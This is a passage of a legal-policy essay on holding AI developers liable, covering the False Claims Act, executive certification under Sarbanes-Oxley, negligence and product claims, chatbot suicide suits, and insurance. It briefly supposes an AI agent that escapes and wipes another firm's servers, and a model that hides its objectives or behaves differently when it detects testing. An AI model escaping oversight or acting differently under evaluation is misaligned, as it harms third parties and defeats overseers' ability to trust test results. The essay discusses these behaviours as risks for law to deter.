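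Continued payment by the government could be a serious obstacle in AI cases. An agency that has built its work around one developer's model can't easily stop paying for it, and a judge may wrongly conclude that the agency kept paying because it didn't care about the false statement. The agency would be better placed if it had objected in writing or withheld part of the money.

The materiality test suits AI safety better in one respect than its counterpart in securities law, which covers only what matters to investors. An agency can refuse to buy a model because it might hurt the public. If agencies do refuse such models, an assurance about that danger is material.

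### When the rule is ambiguous

Knowledge under the act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Until 2023, contractors in some courts had a strong defense when the rule they had broken was vague. SuperValu and Safeway, two supermarket chains with pharmacies, had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices to federal health programs. Whistleblowers sued, alleging that both chains offered discounts widely but reported the higher prices. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies. It held that their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable, so their actual beliefs did not matter.

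The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023), a company can't escape liability by thinking of a reasonable interpretation afterwards. The plaintiff can succeed by showing that the company knew its claim was false, that it saw a substantial risk that the claim was false and avoided finding out, or that it saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submitted the claim anyway.

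Liability under this act depends on how the laboratory's own staff understood the word "watched." Its lawyers might argue, with some basis, that an engineer who reviews a recording on Monday has "watched" Saturday's test run. That argument would fail if the head of safety had written to a colleague in February that the agency obviously meant live supervision and would never check. If everyone at the laboratory sincerely thought recordings were enough, there would be no liability, even though the tests were no safer. OpenAI's argument that its safety framework was ambiguous would likewise raise the question of how its own staff had understood the words.

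Companies have kept trying the older defense that they reasonably interpreted the rules. Eli Lilly made this argument about the rules for calculating drug prices, but the Seventh Circuit upheld a $193 million award against it, as Bloomberg Law's *Eli Lilly Loses Appeal of $193 Million Award in Fraud Suit* (2025) reports.

### The cost of twenty false invoices

The penalty for each false claim is between $14,308 and $28,619, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) gives the same range. The penalties for twenty false invoices therefore total between $286,160 and $572,380.

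Damages are harder to predict because they depend on what the missing supervision was worth to the agency. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a contractor concealed conflicts of interest while advising the nuclear regulator. The appeals court for Washington, D.C. held that the jury had to be free to consider the value of the advice the government had received, so a false assurance does not automatically make everything the government bought worthless.

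| The agency's loss | Triple damages | Total with penalties | Whistleblower's share (15% to 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million: it can't use an agent tested this way | $30 million | $30.3 to $30.6 million | $4.5 to $9.2 million |
| $1 million: it would have paid $9 million for the same agent | $3 million | $3.3 to $3.6 million | $0.5 to $1.1 million |
| Nothing: the agent works as well as it would have anyway | $0 | $286,160 to $572,380, or nothing in some courts | $43,000 to $172,000, or nothing |

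The issue in the bottom row decided the SuperValu case, which went to trial in 2025, fourteen years after the whistleblowers had filed it. The jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, but not that the claims had cost the government anything. In *United States of America et al v. Supervalu Inc et al* (Myerscough, 2025), the trial judge ruled that the whistleblowers were not entitled to penalties either, because the Seventh Circuit treats a resulting loss as part of the case. Some other circuits allow penalties without a loss. The case is on appeal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2026) describes the business group's brief asking the Seventh Circuit to rule out penalties where the government has lost nothing. A developer that gave a false assurance about testing would rely on the same argument if its model then caused no trouble.

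Penalties also depend on how often a company bills. If the laboratory had billed weekly, it would have sent about 87 invoices and faced penalties of $1.2 million to $2.5 million for the same unstaffed desk. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million against a medical practice that had overcharged Medicare by a total of $755.54 across 214 claims.

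Most cases settle for less than these maximums, often for around twice the loss. The Justice Department has long refrained from demanding penalties in settlements, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The laboratory in the middle row of the table might settle for about $2 million. A large developer could easily pay that and would probably worry more about losing eligibility for future government contracts.

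### Employees who sue on the government's behalf

An investor who suspects that no one is staffing the desk can't demand the roster until her suit survives a motion to dismiss. The employee who draws up the roster already has it, and the False Claims Act lets him sue in the government's name, in what is called a qui tam suit. He files in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. He typically receives between 15% and 30% of any recovery, with higher percentages if he proceeds without the government.

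Most of the money recovered under the act comes from suits brought by whistleblowers. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of that year's record total to these qui tam suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new ones, up from 980 the year before. According to Gibson Dunn, firms and individuals who search public data for signs of fraud have filed more than 45% of the suits since fiscal year 2024, so the rise doesn't mean that the number of employees coming forward grew as much. These outsiders would find little evidence for an AI case, because spending data can't show who was at a desk on Saturday. The act also limits suits based on information that is already public.

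Whether Congress could give private people this power is in dispute. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, holding that a whistleblower exercises a federal officer's authority without having been properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit vacated that decision on September 1, 2026. It held that whistleblowers are not officers and sent the case back for the judge to consider two further objections (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA*, 2026). These are that the Constitution vests executive power in the president alone and that only the president may "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed.

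Qui tam suits continue in the meantime. Holland & Knight (2026) lists the defendants' deadlines as October 16 to request a rehearing and November 30 to petition the Supreme Court. Defendants have raised the same objections in two other appeals, *Penelow v. Janssen* and *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Seyfarth notes that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have signaled interest in the question. If the Supreme Court struck down the qui tam provisions, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would lose the whistleblowers who bring it most of its cases. A new federal AI statute with a similar whistleblower clause would face the same objections, but a state statute would not, because the objections concern the president's powers.

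### Security promises without a breach

The closest precedents for a false assurance about AI safety are cases about computer security. The Justice Department collected more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). That was less than 1% of what it recovered under the act that year, mostly from health care companies, but the cybersecurity total had more than tripled in each of the last two years.

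The most instructive of the nine involved Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, gave its product security staff too few resources, and falsely claimed that the software met international and federal standards. Nobody had to show that a hacker had exploited the flaws, and according to Mayer Brown, no data breach had occurred when the whistleblower sued. Illumina paid $9.8 million, $1.9 million of which went to the whistleblower, Erica Lenore, a former director at the company (Justice Department, *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*).

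Illumina denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. The settlement contains no finding of liability, and no court decided whether the security promises were material to the agencies. Illumina might have had a decent argument that they were not, if the agencies would have bought the machines anyway.

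Other contractors settled over claims that were even easier to check. Defense contractors rate themselves against a federal list of 110 security requirements, on a scale from -203 to 110. MORSECORP reported a score of 104. Its own consultant later put the score at -142, and the company waited almost a year to correct the figure. It settled for $4.6 million. A major research university paid $1.25 million over missing security measures on 15 military and space contracts, again with no allegation that anyone had broken into its systems.

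Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees this work, said in January 2026 that the cases are "not about data breaches" but about misrepresentations. A company that keeps its promises and gets hacked anyway has not violated the False Claims Act. Basing liability on misrepresentation would suit AI safety, where lawmakers would rather act before a disaster. But the security cases depend on published standards whose items an outsider can check, and no comparable list exists for whether a model is safe.

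### AI vendors as government contractors

The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025). Potential value is the most the government could spend, so actual payments may be much lower. Still, the False Claims Act now covers a good deal of AI work.

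Settlements close to the AI industry have so far concerned ordinary facts. According to GRC Report, AiNET and its former chief executive agreed in August 2026 to pay $1.8 million over allegedly false claims that a data center met the technical standards in an SEC contract. A February 2026 settlement over road building is a better guide to a case about model testing. Two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over federally funded roads in Ohio. According to Gibson Dunn, the government alleged that they had skipped required tests of their asphalt mixes for more than a decade and submitted results copied from earlier reports. A developer that reused an old model's test results for a new one would be in much the same position. The government did not have to prove that the roads were crumbling, and it would not have to prove that the new model was dangerous.

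An administration can also add new assurances to contracts without an act of Congress. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to require that the language models they buy meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In March 2026 he ordered them to make contractors certify that they do not engage in what the order calls racially discriminatory diversity activities. The next month a technology company paid about $17.1 million in the Justice Department's first settlement over its employment practices under these contracts.

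A president could require a certificate about test logs or weekend supervision just as quickly, and a successor could withdraw the requirement. Such a certificate would also be easier to prove false, because whether a person sat at a desk is a question of fact, while a contractor, its employees and a jury could disagree in good faith about "ideological neutrality".

### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

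Under the False Claims Act, the company usually pays, and often no individual has vouched for the statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 instead requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its accounts. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, where senior executives had claimed not to know what their accountants were doing.

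Section 302 requires each of the two officers to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each certifies that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and its financial statements fairly present the company's condition. The officers also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They must state that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses in them and any fraud by the people who run them.

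Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not comply faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the false certification is willful, the limits are $5 million and 20 years.

Under Section 404, management assesses the controls over financial reporting once a year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. The audit is the expensive part, because the company has to document each control before the auditor can test it.

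The paragraphs on controls are meant to stop an executive from using the words "based on my knowledge" to benefit from ignorance, since the officer also vouches for a system that is supposed to report problems to senior management. In practice many companies use sub-certification, in which the heads of divisions sign similar statements to the chief executive and their own subordinates sign to them. If the laboratory's chief executive had to certify that a person watched every test run, she would ask the head of safety to sign first, and he would ask whoever draws up the roster. That person would have to lie in writing, report that nobody was watching on some weekends, or refuse to sign. Sub-certification works less well if each person signs just because the person below did.

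### What the signatures changed

Investors do not seem to have learned much from the first certifications. In June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the top officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most by August 14. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared companies that certified on time with the few that did not, and found no significant reaction in share prices, trading volume or volatility for either group.

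This could mean that the signature was worthless, or that investors already knew which companies had dubious accounts. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied 42 bank holding companies under the same order and found that those that certified early did rise in value, particularly if their finances were hard for outsiders to judge. Her sample is small, but a similar effect is plausible for AI developers, which are at least as hard to judge as banks. Neither study could measure whether the threat of prison made executives more careful, because a price reaction only reflects what investors learned that day.

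There is better evidence on Section 404 because it had an arbitrary cutoff. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay complying. Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared otherwise similar companies on either side of that cutoff. Some had deliberately kept their public shares below it, so he predicted which companies would have to comply from their size in 2002, before they had reason to do this. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended, but on balance it lowered the market value of these small companies. This is weak evidence about the effect on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, for which the same paperwork is a tiny expense. But the fact that some companies stayed below the cutoff suggests that some AI developers would stay just below a similar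 cutoff in an AI law.

The most worrying finding is that, to raise reported earnings, executives switched from adjusting accounting estimates to changing the business itself. A manager can adjust an estimate by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, for example, or change the business by cutting research or offering discounts in December to bring sales forward. Certification deters the first method much more than the second, because a December discount is real and the accounts record it accurately.

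In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys looked for earnings manipulation through accounting and through business decisions in about 87,000 annual observations of US companies from 1987 to 2005. They estimated what each company's accounting adjustments, production costs, discretionary spending and cash flow should have been, and treated unusual departures from those estimates as signs of manipulation. Accounting manipulation rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions fell until 2002 and then rose. Companies that only just met an earnings target showed the same shift.

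The study has no control group, and Sarbanes-Oxley came at about the same time as Enron's collapse, new audit rules and a recession, so the law may not explain all of the changes. The measures are also indirect, since a company may cut research for good reasons. But the mechanism would apply easily to AI. If an officer had to certify that a person watched every test run, the laboratory could keep the certificate true by running fewer tests or renaming some of them "demonstrations", which would leave its models less well tested.

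### Proving what the signatory knew

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. He ran HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five men who had served as his chief financial officer pleaded guilty and testified against him, and one of them had secretly recorded him for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the five had run the fraud themselves, hidden it from him and then blamed him to get lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

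Four years later, an Alabama judge in a shareholders' civil suit heard much the same account, found that Scrushy had known about the fraud, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. A civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The acquittal is therefore a better argument against relying on criminal penalties than against requiring signatures.

The certificate did affect Weston Smith, then HealthSouth's chief financial officer, who balked at signing in August 2002. He eventually signed, but the following March he went to the authorities, and the fraud became public within days. Scrushy's subordinates may have been easier to frighten than he was.

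Some consequences don't depend on proving knowledge. Under Section 304 of the act, the SEC can make the two officers repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts. The Ninth Circuit held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. It also held that the SEC can bring a civil case against an officer for signing a false certificate.

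### An officer's certificate for an AI model

An AI developer's officer could truthfully certify what the company did and found, but not everything a reader wants to know about the model.

| Statement | Could an officer sign it? | What would show that it was false |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran the listed tests on the version we released." | Yes | Logs that show an earlier version |
| "This report includes every test result that exceeded our risk thresholds." | Yes, after asking each evaluation team | One missing result |
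| "I have reported all unresolved safety objections from evaluation staff to the board." | Yes, if staff have a reliable way to raise objections with her | An objection the board never saw |
| "Our tests found no sign that the model conceals its objectives." | Yes, if she also describes the tests and their limits | A flagged log that the company ignored |
| "The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon." | No | One successful attempt |
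| "The model has no concealed objectives." | No | Possibly nothing anyone can yet measure |

The fifth statement is falsifiable, but nobody can know that it is true, because testers can try only a small fraction of the ways people might use a model. A statement can therefore be precise enough for a court even though no careful person should certify it. The last statement is even harder to certify, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes a clean result weak evidence.

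Catastrophic risk is harder to certify than a company's accounts because there is no agreed procedure for converting test results into a level of risk. When an executive certifies that accounts "fairly present" a company's condition, detailed accounting rules give the phrase meaning, and an auditor can apply them independently. An officer could certify that she believes the catastrophic risk is low and explain why. Under *Omnicare*, she would not be liable if she was sincere and had the basis for her belief that readers would assume. A law that made her certify the level of risk as a fact would select for executives who are reckless or have not understood the question.

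California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, handled this fairly well. Developers of the most expensive models would have sent the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would have included an assessment of the harm the model could do and of the risk that the company's precautions were insufficient. The signatory would also have had to describe how she had verified compliance, including which materials she had reviewed. An earlier version would have exposed signatories to prosecution for perjury, but the bill's author replaced that with civil penalties after the industry objected.

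The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, a bill in Congress, would have required companies to certify that their highest-risk systems met federal testing standards, but it did not become law. The EU's AI Act calls for a signed declaration that each high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, conforms to the law. The declaration must give the signatory's name and function, but the company takes responsibility. The requirement does not cover general-purpose models as such. Defense contractors, including AI developers that handle sensitive military data, already have to name a senior official who affirms that they comply with security standards. A careless affirmation can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, as Mayer Brown warns. SB 53, which California adopted a year after the veto, forbids false statements about catastrophic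 risk but does not require any particular officer to sign a company's statements.

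## Proving that an AI system caused harm

An injured person can sue a developer that has never signed or published anything about safety. Suppose a developer's AI agent wipes another company's servers and causes $10 million of damage. To win a negligence claim, the servers' owner must prove duty, carelessness, causation, foreseeability and loss. The developer's own statements can be evidence on most of these points.

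### Duty

Courts are often reluctant to hold that a company must protect a stranger. Megan Garcia faced this problem when she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had become deeply attached to chatbot characters on Character Technologies' app, and he died by suicide in February 2024. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with him.

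In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Garcia's negligence claim proceed. The judge agreed that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell, but Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. To show that the risk was foreseeable, the complaint alleged, among other things, that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by Character Technologies' founders and that Google employees had raised concerns that users would read too much meaning into the text. The judge had to treat these allegations as true, so the ruling establishes only that they would be enough if Garcia could prove them.

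If the laboratory's safety framework lists escaping agents as a risk, the server owner could use the framework in the same way. Omitting the risk would not help the laboratory much, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and competitors' frameworks would probably list it.

### Carelessness or a defect

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. Suppose a laboratory could have hired someone to monitor its AI system on weekends for $200,000 a year, which would have removed a 3% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. The expected saving is $300,000 a year, so under this test the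 laboratory should have hired the monitor.

Juries rarely see figures this clear, so they rely heavily on what other careful companies do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that norms for AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. Published frameworks may gradually supply those norms, even in cases against developers that publish nothing.

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff challenges the product instead of the company's conduct. Courts have usually treated software as a service, but the judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

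The distinction between ideas and design features will suit some plaintiffs better than others. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a complaint about design. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, say that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use that technology for conversations about self-harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit over a schedule that the chatbot allegedly devised for tapering off anti-seizure medication. The harm in that case came from the advice itself, which OpenAI could call an idea rather than a design feature.

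A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The plaintiff must show that a warning would have changed what happened, and Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if warned. A system card might warn a business customer adequately, but few teenagers or parents read one. A warning to customers would not have helped the server owner, which was not a customer.

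### Dangerous activities and public nuisance

For agent testing to count as an abnormally dangerous activity, the server owner would have to show that the testing is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, but very few organizations test agents that can break into other companies' systems, so the owner should define the activity narrowly. A developer's public warnings about catastrophe would support the claim, while its assurances that safeguards keep the risk low would support the defense. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful.

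A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean water or safe streets. Governments bring most of these suits, because a private plaintiff must have suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. A company's statements can be central to the case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability against paint makers because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing the hazard. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court reversed a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, declining to extend public nuisance law to the sale of products.

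| Route | What the plaintiff must show | What the developer's statements contribute | Main obstacle for AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Less than reasonable care | Evidence of the risks it foresaw and the precautions it thought sensible | Few settled standards of care |
| Product liability | A defective design or an inadequate warning | Evidence of what users expected; a missing warning can be the defect | Software may be a service, and an unreleased agent has no buyer |
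| Abnormally dangerous activity | High danger despite reasonable care, and uncommon use | Public warnings help the plaintiff; claims of good safeguards help the developer | Courts rarely add to the category |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a shared right | Evidence that it promoted a use it knew to be hazardous | Many courts resist applying it to products |

### Cause, foreseeability and blame

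The server owner probably has logs that trace the intrusion to the agent. Raine's parents have a harder task, because they must persuade a jury that their son would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. OpenAI answered their suit in November 2025 by blaming his misuse of the product and saying that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

A plaintiff does not always need to explain how a model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A company also cannot easily shift responsibility to its software. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal ruled against the airline in 2024. California has since barred developers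 and users of AI from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Jurors may still blame the AI system, which can leave the victim with less money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans each divided fault in two accidents among the AI system, its user, the company deploying it and the victim. About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one accident. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally bear fault and asked for a new division.

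Three participants initially gave the same answer for one accident: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them later moved the AI's 15% to the deployer, for a total of 55%. Another raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%. If the loss is $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer owes $55,000 under the first of these revised answers and $30,000 under the second.

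In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants shifted some of its blame to the victim or user. Much of this shift came from raising everyone's share in proportion, but 27% went beyond that. The participants read short scenarios without lawyers or deliberation, and in two of the four scenarios the deployer had not contributed to the accident, so blaming someone else was reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for all the compensation the victim is due. That would help when the other defendants can't pay, but it would not restore compensation the victim lost because jurors had blamed them.

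A user's recklessness can break the causal chain between a defect and an injury, unless the maker should have expected that recklessness. The main American verdict on this point concerns a car.

### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he dropped his phone and bent down to find it, the car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the plaintiffs alleged that drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. McGee's inattention was predictable, since the car had disabled Autopilot for that reason 23 times in the three months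 he had owned it.

Tesla's instructions told drivers not to use Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, but its public statements gave a different impression. The judge let the jury consider punitive damages, which punish egregious conduct. That made chief executive Elon Musk's remarks relevant, such as his claim that Autopilot was safer than a human driver. The plaintiffs also said that the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead, according to Fortune (2025). They didn't need to show that Benavides had heard any of this.

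In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders, because in most states McGee would have recovered nothing under the same split of fault if he had been the injured plaintiff.

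The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026) and was not persuaded that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, 2026). That limit would leave a total of roughly $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes the Chamber's own brief against the verdict.

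Other plaintiffs have sued Tesla for misrepresentation as well as defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a misrepresentation claim over a 2023 crash into a fire truck proceed, finding the name "Autopilot" itself misleading. Tesla settled before trial, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

### Chatbot cases in late 2026

No lawsuit over a chatbot's role in a death appears to have reached a jury. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, and the court dismissed it but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The deal also covered several other families (Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026)). As a result, no appeals court reviewed the ruling that the app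 was a product, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

The Raine case is now part of a group of suits called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). There were about two dozen suits in July, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Separately, a federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

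Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states sued OpenAI in the same week.

### The EU's new directive

European claimants will find several of these steps easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts consider how the maker presented a product when judging whether it is defective, so advertising matters here as well.

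If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

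Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court presumes that defect or link, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. A family suing over a chatbot would not have to explain why the model produced a particular answer.

The server owner would get nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A company can also defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may restrict that defense. The defense could become a major point of dispute in cases involving frontier models.

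### Disasters too large to pay for

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects safety. Suppose a laboratory is worth $100 billion and runs a yearly risk of one in a thousand of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the laboratory can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected cost is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard is worth four times its price to society. A negligence rule reduces this problem somewhat, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing.

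Disasters also tend to have many contributors. One company might train a model, another modify it, and a criminal use it, and each could blame the others. If the harm takes fifteen years to appear, the executives who took the risk will probably have left, and the company may no longer exist. In the extreme case, a catastrophe leaves no courts or no plaintiffs, so a developer has no reason to fear being sued over it.

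### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The company would pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happened, because afterward it might be unable to pay, or no one might be left to sue it.

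Suppose that for every 1,000 escapes like the one that wiped the servers, one causes a $2 trillion disaster. The laboratory could pay only $100 billion, leaving $1.9 trillion uncompensated. Dividing this by 1,000 gives punitive damages of $1.9 billion for each escape, on top of the $10 million for the servers. The laboratory would then buy the $500 million safeguard if it expected at least one escape every three years.

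The figure of one in 1,000 is hard to justify because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Experts might disagree by a factor of ten in either direction, which would put the award anywhere from $190 million to $19 billion. At one in ten, the award would be $190 billion, and the laboratory would be judgment-proof again. The proposal also depends on near misses, so it would do nothing about a system that behaves well until it causes a disaster, and it would give companies a strong motive to hide small accidents.

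American courts would probably resist awards of this size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's would be 190 times the compensation. The Court had upheld a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm to the plaintiff, whereas Weil's calculation counts harm to everyone. Most states also reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so legislatures would have to change the law before courts could award them for ordinary negligence.

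### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to insure against harm they couldn't pay for. Insurance gives victims a source of money, but it can make the insured company less careful, an effect called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer.

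For insurance to reward precautions, the premium has to depend on what the developer does. If supervision cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%, a fair premium falls from $10 million to $5 million, so a watcher costing $200,000 is well worth hiring. If the insurer can't tell which developers supervise their systems and charges everyone $7.5 million, hiring a watcher doesn't lower the developer's premium. Insurers can also inspect their customers, require certain precautions, leave part of each loss with the developer, or pay for safety research. But they have sometimes weakened the incentive to take care, by underpricing risks to win business or by encouraging customers to comply only on paper and conceal information.

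Trout therefore prefers a narrow mandate covering catastrophic risks. It would encourage developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally owned by its members, and forbid them to insure only through their own subsidiaries. A single insurer would have less reason to compete by ignoring danger, but regulators would depend heavily on its judgment. There may also be too little money available, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus, so the mandate would probably need to cap required coverage well below the worst-case loss.

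### Whether lawsuits improve safety

Some of the best evidence on whether liability prevents harm comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. Patient safety in hospitals gradually worsened in those states compared with others, which suggests that the threat of larger awards had made hospitals more careful. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the US military, whose active-duty members can't sue over treatment at military hospitals. Immunity appeared to reduce spending on inpatient care by about 5% without measurably harming patients, so liability may lead doctors to order some useless tests.

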